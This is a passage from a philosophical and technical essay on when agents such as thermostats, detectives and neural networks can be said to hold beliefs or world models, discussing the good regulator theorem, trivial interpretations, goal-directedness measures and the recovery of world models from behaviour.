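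Whether the doorstop has beliefs depends on one's theory of belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as having certain beliefs is enough for having them. On this view, the doorstop would have beliefs if an interpretation only had to be consistent. Dennett also requires the interpretation to add predictive power, which rules out the doorstop, as it did the lectern. Virgo and colleagues claim only that the interpretation is available, so the doorstop does not refute their theorem, but it limits what can be inferred from the theorem.

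### How little consistency demands

Two belief maps are consistent for every agent and every model. One treats every environment state as possible whatever the agent's state, and the other treats none as possible.

Adding a goal usually rules out both trivial attributions, that the regulator believes nothing is possible and that it believes everything is possible. A subjective good regulator must believe that something is possible in at least one state, and it can believe that everything is possible only if failure cannot happen.

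An observer who may choose any model can still get around these limits. Take a world with a single state w, which never changes and always sends the same sensor value s₀:

f(w, a) = (w, s₀) for every action a.

Let every agent state have the belief {w}, and let w count as success. If the agent receives s₀, the exact posterior is {w}, which matches the next state's belief, as required. Any other sensor value is subjectively impossible, so it imposes no condition. Every Moore machine, including the thermostat wired backwards, is therefore a subjective good regulator of this world.

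Switching to probabilities does not remove the problem. Virgo and colleagues (2021) point out that every machine has an interpretation under a model with nothing to learn, and that a machine with enough noise has only trivial interpretations.

The available attributions can also be very different. In the standard theory of rational choice, a person's preferences between gambles fix the value they place on each outcome, except for the choice of a zero point and a unit. McGregor and colleagues contrast this with their own theory, in which the imagined worlds that fit one behaviour may be of "very different character". For any deterministic system, one of these worlds is tailored to require exactly what the system does.

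### The charge that the theorem restates its premise

A sceptic can go further and say that the theorem has no content, because the regulating set is a list of pairs and the belief map is the same list grouped by agent state. Saying that an agent stays on target because its beliefs update correctly would then only restate that it stays on target.

The sceptic is right that the interpretation adds no information about the agent. Because the theorem is an equivalence, an observer who learns that a suitable belief map exists for the real environment can conclude only that the agent can succeed.

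But staying on target and updating correctly are defined separately, so the proof had to show that they match. They match because the environment can affect the agent only through its sensors. Suppose a hot room could also warp the thermostat's casing and flip its switch, and the observer had left this out of the sensor values. The thermostat might still keep the room in range, but the beliefs derived from its regulating set might no longer update correctly.

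Whether an attribution is informative also depends on the choice of model. Interpreting the backwards thermostat as living in a one-state world is uninformative because it requires nothing of the thermostat. When the model is the real room and the goal is 19 to 25 °C, the backwards thermostat has no regulating set, because it eventually lets the room leave that range whatever state it starts in. By the theorem, no consistent belief map about the real room lets it believe that it is succeeding, unless all its beliefs are empty.

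Using the real environment therefore separates regulators that work from those that don't. But doorstops and detectives both work, so to tell them apart, the observer has to look at what the task demands.

### When beliefs have to vary

Some tasks rule out a constant belief. Virgo and colleagues do not state a condition for this, but one follows from their theorem in a few lines.

Suppose the goal concerns only the environment, so that success means being in some set H of environment states, whatever the agent's state. Suppose also that no constant action is good enough. That is, for each action a, there is no non-empty set of states within H that the environment never leaves while the agent keeps repeating a. Then any belief map read off a regulating set takes at least two different non-empty values. The proof is by contradiction:

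1. Suppose every non-empty belief is the same set B. At least one agent state x has this belief, because the regulating set is non-empty. Let a be the action the agent takes in x.
2. Take any environment state y in B. The pair (x, y) is in the regulating set, so the next pair (x′, y′) is too. The belief of x′ therefore contains y′, so it is non-empty and must be B.
3. So a takes every member of B to another member of B, and repeating a keeps the environment in B for ever. Since the regulating set lies within the good set, B lies within H. This contradicts the assumption that no constant action is good enough.

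If the working thermostat always heated, the room would eventually rise above 25 °C, and if it never heated, the room would fall below 19 °C. Its beliefs therefore have to vary, whichever regulating set the observer picks. The beliefs of the thermostat with cut wires don't have to vary, because its cave stays at 22 °C whatever it does. The two-button agent's beliefs also have to vary, since holding down either button leads to failure within three steps.

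The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It does not cover the real detective, because always accusing the butler works in some cases. The observer can get around this by requiring success over a stated range of cases. If every non-empty belief is the same set B, then B must contain every environment state that appears in the regulating set. So the beliefs must vary if no constant action succeeds from all of those states. Suppose the regulating set must include cases in which the butler is guilty and others in which the gardener is. No single accusation is right in all of them, so a detective who meets this requirement must have varying beliefs, and the lazy detective cannot meet it.

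Beliefs can vary without depending on anything the agent senses. For example, if the two-button agent starts in P with the environment in A, it alternates between its buttons without needing the lamp.

A similar argument shows when the agent's beliefs must depend on its observations. Suppose the agent starts with belief B₀, and no sequence of actions fixed in advance would keep the environment within the goal from every state in B₀. Then at least two sequences of sensor values that the agent considers possible, of equal length, must lead to different beliefs. Otherwise the agent would go through the same beliefs B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on, whatever it sensed. In any possible run, the action at step n would then take every state in Bₙ to a state in Bₙ₊₁, so repeating that run's actions without sensing anything would keep the environment within the goal from every state in B₀.

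The two-button agent meets this condition if it starts in U, believing that the environment is in A0 or B0. After the first press, one possibility requires button 1 and the other requires button 2, and the agent can only tell which to press from the lamp.

These conditions capture at least part of what "intertwined" might mean, because they rule out tasks that an agent could do by always acting the same way or by ignoring what it senses. The conditions either hold or don't, but *What Capable Agents Must Know* has a graded counterpart based on average regret. For instance, if the tasks come from a mixture of regimes, the memory of an agent with low regret must contain something that persistently tracks the current regime. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that aren't told which environment they are in. Such an agent sees only its own history, so its memory must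 hold whatever it knows about its environment.

### Attempts to measure triviality

Virgo and colleagues suggest that one could score an observer's choices numerically, but they don't propose a score. Other researchers have proposed measures for related purposes, but these have their own problems.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a measure of goal-directedness by MacDermott and colleagues. A system scores highly for a goal if assuming that it pursues the goal lets us predict its decisions well. A mouse in a maze gets the lowest score for wanting cheese if it moves at random, and the highest if it always makes the uniquely best move. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. The doorstop scores zero because it has only one action, and the thermostat in the cave also scores zero.

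Rajcic and Søgaard test the measure on odd cases. In one, they replace the mouse with a stone, which cannot move and so does exactly as well as the best possible stone. The zero rule may handle this case. In another, they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Whether the mouse then counts as affecting the outcome depends on how the modeller describes its choices. It is also unclear whether a mouse that scores well wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that the score shows how well a formal model fits a system, and that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

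This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to detect agents automatically. It matters less for Virgo and colleagues, who already say that the observer chooses the goal. But the observer must choose the goal before calculating the score. If the observer could choose the goal and the world to suit the system, any deterministic system should get a high score.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to all behavioural tests, because a system may behave like an agent but work completely differently. It proposes looking at how the system processes information instead.

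An attribution can be trivial even when it is based on a system's internal workings, as research on neural networks shows. Researchers often claim that a network carries out a certain algorithm because they have found a map from the network's internal activity to the algorithm's variables. To test the map, they copy part of the internal activity from one run into another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a map of unlimited complexity can match any network to any algorithm. The paper also reports experiments on untrained language models with random weights. The task was to identify who receives something in a sentence, and the maps passed 100 per cent of the tests.

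One remedy is to allow only linear maps, since the proof then no longer works. But some networks seem to store information non-linearly, and a linear map would miss it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade a map's simplicity against its accuracy. They found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as the language models were trained, so a map's complexity can be informative even when its existence is not.

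*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares this result with Conant and Ashby's theorem and its successors, which also guarantee a map without restricting its form. The theorem by Virgo and colleagues doesn't restrict the form of belief maps either. For an agent with ten on-off components, and so 1,024 states, it would allow the map to be a table of 1,024 unrelated beliefs.

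### Four questions about an attribution

No single number settles whether an attribution is informative, but an observer can ask four questions:

1. Does the belief vary with the agent's state?
2. Does it depend on what the agent has sensed?
3. Is the attributed model simpler than the agent's mechanism?
4. Does the attribution help to predict behaviour in new conditions?

The answers for five attributions are roughly as follows:

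| Attribution | Varies? | Depends on observations? | Simpler? | Predicts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doorstop believes that the door will stay open | no | no | no | no |
| A clock believes that another clock shows the same time | yes | no | no | no |
| A backwards thermostat believes in a world containing a copy of itself | yes | yes | no | no |
| A working thermostat believes that the room is within certain limits | yes | yes | about equal | slightly |
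| A detective believes that certain suspects are still in the running | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The beliefs attributed to the two unconnected clocks in Aberystwyth and Brighton change without depending on observations, as do the beliefs that Baltieri and colleagues derive from a control theorist's model.

The backwards thermostat shows why the first two questions are not enough. With a hidden copy of itself as the model, it passes Biehl and Virgo's test for solving a POMDP. But the observer had to put the whole mechanism into the model, so the attribution saves no effort. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly notes that any circuit in a neural network is an interpretation of itself, but not a very useful one.

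The third question is in tension with the earlier reply to the sceptic. That reply relied on using the real environment as the model, but the real environment is usually far more complicated than the agent, so an observer may prefer a simplified model.

Simplifying can go too far, though. The two-button agent that starts in U only meets A while pressing button 1 and B while pressing button 2. An observer could drop the failure state and use a model in which A and B alternate whichever button the agent presses. The agent's beliefs would be the same as before and would still update correctly. But in this model the buttons do nothing and failure is impossible, so the observer can no longer explain why the agent presses button 1 in P and button 2 in Q.

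An observer who knew everything about a machine, and only wanted to explain what it does now, not predict what it will do, might not need the fourth question. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* argues that people are almost never in that position, because they have seen only a small sample of the behaviour, they may want to know what the system will do after further learning, and the task is often vague.

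The paper gives the example of a child who sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. If the child succeeds with shapes and faces, a psychologist might suppose that the child judges each pair separately and then compares the two judgements. The psychologist would then expect the child to succeed with arrows pointing up and down, which the child has not yet tried. If the child fails with arrows, the psychologist should conclude that the child was not representing sameness in general.

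An observer can test beliefs attributed to a regulator in the same way. When someone points a hairdryer at a thermostat in a cold room, the observer can predict that the thermostat will turn the heating off because it "believes" the room is warm, but the rule "switch off when the sensor is warm" gives the same prediction just as quickly. Now suppose someone plants the gardener's glove at a crime scene. An observer who knows whom the detective suspects can predict which witnesses the detective will question next, even if no one has ever tried to mislead this detective before.

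## What the attributed beliefs show about internal structure

An observer can predict what a detective will do next without looking inside the detective's head. Conant and Ashby hoped for more from their theorem, since they expected neurophysiologists to find models in the brain. Whether the newer theorem supports that hope depends on what one means by having a model. One could make four claims about a regulator, from weakest to strongest:

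1. A consistent belief map exists for it.
2. It has at least as many internal states as there are different beliefs in the map.
3. A simple procedure is enough to work out its belief from its internal state.
4. A distinct part of it represents the environment and causes its behaviour.

Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator has a consistent belief map. Because the map gives each state exactly one belief, a regulator whose map includes ten different beliefs must have at least ten states. The theorem doesn't show that the beliefs are easy to decode, or that some part of the regulator represents the environment.

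### Counting states, decoding them and finding causes

An observer who already knows an agent's states learns nothing new by counting its beliefs. Counting is more useful when the task requires the beliefs to differ. In the two-button task, always taking the same action is not good enough, so any successful agent needs at least two beliefs and therefore at least two states.

The agent in that example had three states, but two are enough for the task. In a two-state agent, state P presses button 1 and state Q presses button 2. The agent starts in P, where it stays if the lamp shows 1 and otherwise moves to Q. From Q it always returns to P. Its beliefs are ψ(P) = {A0, B0, A} and ψ(Q) = {B}, which update consistently and never include failure.

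The states that distinguish one belief from another can be anywhere on the agent's side of the boundary. If a robot finds its way along a corridor by keeping one hand on the wall, the position of its arm may be one of those states, and someone who examined only the robot's computer would miss it.

The theorem does not guarantee that a controller's beliefs are easy to decode from its parts, because it applies however the controller's states are encoded. Suppose the sorting controller has four states, built from two on–off switches. Two of the states go with the belief that the box number is even and two with the belief that it is odd. In one design, the first switch is on in both "even" states and off in both "odd" ones, so looking at that switch is enough. In another, the switches match in the "even" states and differ in the "odd" ones, so one has to compare them. If the two machines move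 through corresponding states and produce the same outputs, they have the same consistent belief maps, apart from the state labels. Decoding a larger machine might require a complete table of its states.

Researchers who study neural networks look for simple decoders directly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to learn a map from the network's internal activity to features of its environment, such as the positions of the pieces in a board game. The researcher often chooses these features in advance, so it can be unclear whether the model is in the network, the decoder or both.

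A decoder can work perfectly on a part of the agent that has no effect on its behaviour. Suppose the car park counter also shows its count on a display in an empty office. Unplugging the display would not affect the barrier. But if an engineer changes the count itself from 63 to 100, the barrier stays down even though 37 spaces are free, which is evidence that the count causes the counter's behaviour. The theorem cannot replace this experiment, because it doesn't divide the agent's state into parts.

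Richens and colleagues warn that such tests can become circular. An agent that responds sensibly to every change in its supposed model must already have a causal model of the world, so a proof that the model exists cannot assume those responses. This is a good objection to such a proof, but it has less force against an experimenter who changes the supposed model and observes how the agent responds.

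### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a more basic objection to describing physical objects in this way. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that any ordinary object can be said to run any simple program. For example, a program might alternate between states A and B. A rock's exact physical state never repeats, so we can list its states at seven successive moments and define A as being in the first, third, fifth or seventh, and B as being in the second, fourth or sixth. The rock then alternates between A and B, as the program requires.

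Searle made a similar point about the wall behind him. He argued that some pattern in the movement of its molecules would match the steps of the word processor WordStar, so the wall was running WordStar by the usual definition of computation. He concluded that computation is something observers assign to an object, rather than part of its physics.

The consistency requirement rules out Putnam's construction as it stands. His table covers only what the rock actually did, whereas a belief map has to work for every state and every sensor value, including combinations that never occur. David Chalmers made a similar reply to Putnam in the 1990s, arguing that a system runs a program only if it would also have responded correctly to other inputs. The consistency requirement is severe when the model is the real environment. In the two-button example, only 16 of the 32,768 possible belief maps were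 consistent and fitted the goal.

The objection returns if the observer may also choose the model. Suppose a machine runs for ever, passing through states x₀, x₁, x₂, … and receiving sensor values s₀, s₁, s₂, …. The observer invents a world with states z₀, z₁, z₂, … that follows a script and sends exactly those values whatever the machine does:

f(z_t, a) = (z_{t+1}, s_t) for every action a.

Let the belief of each machine state x be the set of all z_t for which the machine was in x at step t. These beliefs update correctly. Suppose the machine is in x and receives s. Any z_t in its belief that sends s leads to z_{t+1}, which is in the next state's belief because the machine moved from x to that state at step t after receiving s. Any sensor value that never arrived while the machine was in x is subjectively impossible there, so it imposes no condition.

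The observer can give the scripted states any meaning, such as the successive digits of π. If the machine never returns to an earlier state, the observer can interpret it as always knowing which digit comes next. A thermostat that keeps returning to "on" would have a vaguer belief, covering every digit that came up while it was on. So even with a consistency requirement, an observer can interpret a machine as having beliefs about almost anything. Using the real environment as the model prevents this, and requiring a simple model usually would too, since the script records the entire run.

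Putnam also relied on grouping the rock's physical states however he liked, and the theory doesn't forbid this because it takes the agent's set of states as given. Virgo and colleagues suspect that their models are best seen as interpretations of a system's large-scale "software" level rather than its microscopic parts. An engineer can defend a choice of states for a thermostat by pointing to a switch with two stable positions. Scientists would have to agree on what a brain's software-level states are before they could defend a choice in the same way.

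### What the observer chooses and what the system settles

Virgo and colleagues agree with Searle that the observer chooses the interpretation, but they hold that the patterns in the dynamics that make it possible are real in Dennett's sense. The two-button example supports this, because P allows for A but not B whichever of the 16 regulating sets the observer picks. But this does depend on the goal. If the observer drops the goal of avoiding failure, the pairs (P, F) and (Q, F) form a forward-closed set, and on that interpretation P and Q both believe that the environment has already failed.

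Virgo and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce the observer's role in choosing an agent, a goal and a way of achieving it.

One way to avoid choosing an interpretation is to study every possible division of the world into agent and environment, together with every goal and every valid way of achieving it. The researchers think category theory would suit this. The resulting catalogue would include beliefs attributed to the doorstop as well as those attributed to the detective. It would be useful for showing what many interpretations have in common, as the 16 regulating sets do.

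Another way is to score the choices numerically, but existing measures require someone to fix the goal first. Abel and colleagues argue that deciding whether a system is an agent requires four choices: the system's boundary, the variables for judging whether it causes its own actions, a principle for recognising meaningful goals, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Even with a score for goals, the observer would still have to make the other three choices.

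The remaining suggestion is to take the goal from biology. Autopoietic theory describes a living thing as a system that continually produces its own parts, and treats this self-maintenance as more fundamental than any other goal. The good set could therefore contain every state in which the system still exists. For an animal, this is less arbitrary than a temperature range. But a granite boulder also continues to exist for a long time, so the observer would still need a way to exclude things that last without doing anything, and would have to decide when a changing organism has stopped being the same system. Virgo and colleagues add that, in autopoietic theory, an organism maintains its whole organisation and not just a few variables, and that describing this mathematically is beyond the scope of their paper.

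Enactivists share this interest in self-maintenance but tend to distrust the word "model". They hold that an organism understands its surroundings by acting in them to stay alive, rather than by building an inner copy. A common example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Its metabolism makes sugar matter to it as food, and explaining this does not require a picture of sugar inside the cell. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further and deny that simple organisms have any states that could be true or false. A state can vary with something without making a claim about it, as a tree's rings vary with its age.

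This criticism is fair to anyone who treats the theorem as evidence of inner pictures, but it has less force against the theorem itself, because a belief map does not require them. Virgo and colleagues reply that their models arise from the dynamics rather than being posited to explain them, and that in living things the models may be closer to what enactivists call meaning than to a computer's representation. Hutto and Myin could still object that attributed beliefs are true or false only because an observer has paired the organism's states with sets of environment states. Virgo and colleagues would presumably agree, since they define an interpretation as such a pairing.

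### Two searches for a privileged answer

Friston's free energy principle leaves an observer much less to choose. McGregor and colleagues point out that researchers using it tend to look for a single, privileged belief for each state of a system, based on the environment where the system is actually or typically found.

In the versions closest to the work described here, the system and its surroundings have reached a statistical steady state, in which the probabilities of their joint states no longer change. A boundary called a *Markov blanket* separates inside from outside, so once we know the boundary's state, the inside gives no further information about the outside. For each boundary state, the steady state determines a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over outside states. The internal state is interpreted as representing the belief given by that distribution.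 For example, if a boundary state usually occurs with internal state x and an outside temperature near 5 °C, then x represents the belief that it is about 5 °C outside.

This method solves the problem of the digits of π, because the model comes from the real surroundings. But it assumes a steady state, and Virgo and colleagues suspected in 2021 that this assumption was what supplied the model. Their approach doesn't need the assumption, because the observer supplies the model separately. A steady state is a strong assumption for living things, because an animal that grows, ages and dies is not in one over its lifetime.

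Critics have also questioned the mathematics. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues studied some of the simplest systems to which the principle should apply, made up of a few linearly connected variables disturbed by noise. They found that the required conditions held only for a narrow range of parameters, and that a central step wrongly equates the change in the average state with the average change in the state. Biehl and two other colleagues published a technical critique of earlier derivations in 2021. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, including Baltieri, objected that a Markov blanket is originally a tool in a scientist's statistical model, and that treating it as a physical boundary requires further philosophical assumptions. If they are right, the boundary still depends partly on the observer's choices.

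In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues look for a privileged answer in how a system responds to changes in the effects of its actions. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Because of ice on the floor, it moves in its chosen direction only 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability

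0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and going left finds it with probability 0.3. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn from repeated trials. If the mouse switches to going left, this is evidence that it was going right in order to get the cheese.

A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say much the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The finished program would not adapt to a changed environment unless someone retrained it, but the training process would have produced a different program if the environment had been different.

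The thermostat's designers wanted a warm room and would have changed the thermostat to get one. That is a reason to attribute this goal to the thermostat rather than another, and it does not depend on what an observer finds convenient. The observer still decides which variables to include and whether the design process is part of the system, and the thermostat is an agent only if the design process is included.

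The test can also distinguish between a system's parts. Kenton and colleagues apply it to a program with an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates how good each action would be. The critic's estimates change when the world responds differently to actions, while the actor changes only when those estimates do. The test therefore identifies two agents with different goals inside one program, where a less careful analysis might find only one. This is evidence about which parts respond to what, but it does not identify the beliefs that go with each internal state.

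### Recovering a world model from behaviour

In Virgo and colleagues' work, a belief map concerns the environment's current state, and the observer supplies the rules by which that state changes. Richens and colleagues instead assume that the agent can see the current state, and try to recover the rules from the agent's behaviour.

The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent receives a goal and then acts without randomness. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's *depth*. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

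The observer recovers P by offering the agent a choice of bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.7, and the robot will push it ten times. It can either start with action a and aim for the door to open at most r times, or start with a different action, b, and aim for more than r openings. The chance of at most six openings is about 35 per cent, so b is the better choice when r is 6. The chance of at most seven is about 62 per cent, so a is better when r is 7. The observer can find this switch by seeing only the robot's first action for each r, and so estimate that the probability is about 0.7. If the robot sometimes makes the worse choice, the switching point is harder to locate, but longer sequences compensate for this.

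The result depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that one can infer nothing definite about any transition probability from the behaviour of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work next, but not how likely it is to work. They also tested their method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

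Two papers from 2026 revise the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act at random and cannot see the whole state. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals are about the real states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. To do well at the goals in the proof, it only has to pick the more likely bet at the start and then move at random. Cifuentes points out that if the goals were about what the agent observes, an agent that sees every state as the same would not need to know any transition probabilities.

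Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is competent at everything. They prove that for any permitted failure rate δ below 1, a suboptimal agent that chooses its actions from the current state alone does worse than δ allows on some sufficiently deep goal. The objection affects Richens and colleagues' theorem as stated more than its proof, which they note uses only a small set of about n goals. Lu and colleagues check one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. In a maze with 625 squares, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay on transitions that had passed the check. It often went round in circles when its task involved a pen and paper on transitions that had failed.

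The three results give these limits on the error in a recovered probability. In the second row, L is ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)). The last column uses P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and a goal depth of 201.

| | Goal depth | Largest error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | n | √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))) | 0.053 |
| Cifuentes | 2n + 1 | √(2P(1 − P)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n | 0.079 |
| Lu and colleagues | n | 1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ) | 0.034 |

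The limit from Lu and colleagues is the lowest in this example, but with δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5 it never falls below 0.031, while the others shrink towards zero as the goals get deeper. Lu and colleagues' check also requires the real probability, or a good estimate of it, to certify the agent's version, so it is better suited to auditing an agent in a known environment than to learning about an unknown one.

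Lu and colleagues also prove that if an agent does badly at a set of goals in the real world, an observer can construct another world in which the same behaviour counts as competent, and that this world must differ from the real one in at least one transition. An observer who only looks for a model that makes the behaviour sensible may therefore find a false one. The same freedom in choosing a model let the observer attribute beliefs about the digits of π.

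Agents with only one goal reveal much less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an agent that maximises a discounted reward that depends on the state and is not the same in every state. If all environments with n states and m actions are equally likely beforehand, learning the agent's optimal policy provides n log₂ m bits of information about which environment it is in. This is because nearly every environment has exactly one optimal policy, and each of the mⁿ policies is optimal in an equal share of environments. With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy provides about 46 bits, whereas fully describing the environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities. A thermostat has only one job, so it is closer to this case than to the agents that Richens and colleagues describe.

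All these results concern behaviour. Richens and colleagues argue that a network's internal activity must also contain the recovered model, since that activity determines what the network does. They add that their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. In principle, a huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy their assumptions. An observer could recover the door's probability from many entries, but no single part of the table would represent the door.

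Work on networks trained on many tasks describes the mechanism more closely. Pedro Ortega and colleagues argued in 2019 that if a network with memory learns to predict well across a whole family of tasks, its memory must track what a Bayesian reasoner would need to remember. For coins with unknown biases, this means the numbers of heads and tails. The argument describes the ideal result of training and does not limit the error of any particular network. In 2020, Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues trained such networks on prediction and gambling tasks and compared their internal states with those of ideal Bayesian agents. They found maps between the two that let each approximately simulate the other. This is evidence that beliefs can be decoded from a trained network's internal states, but the fit was only approximate and would not satisfy the exact consistency equation of 2021.
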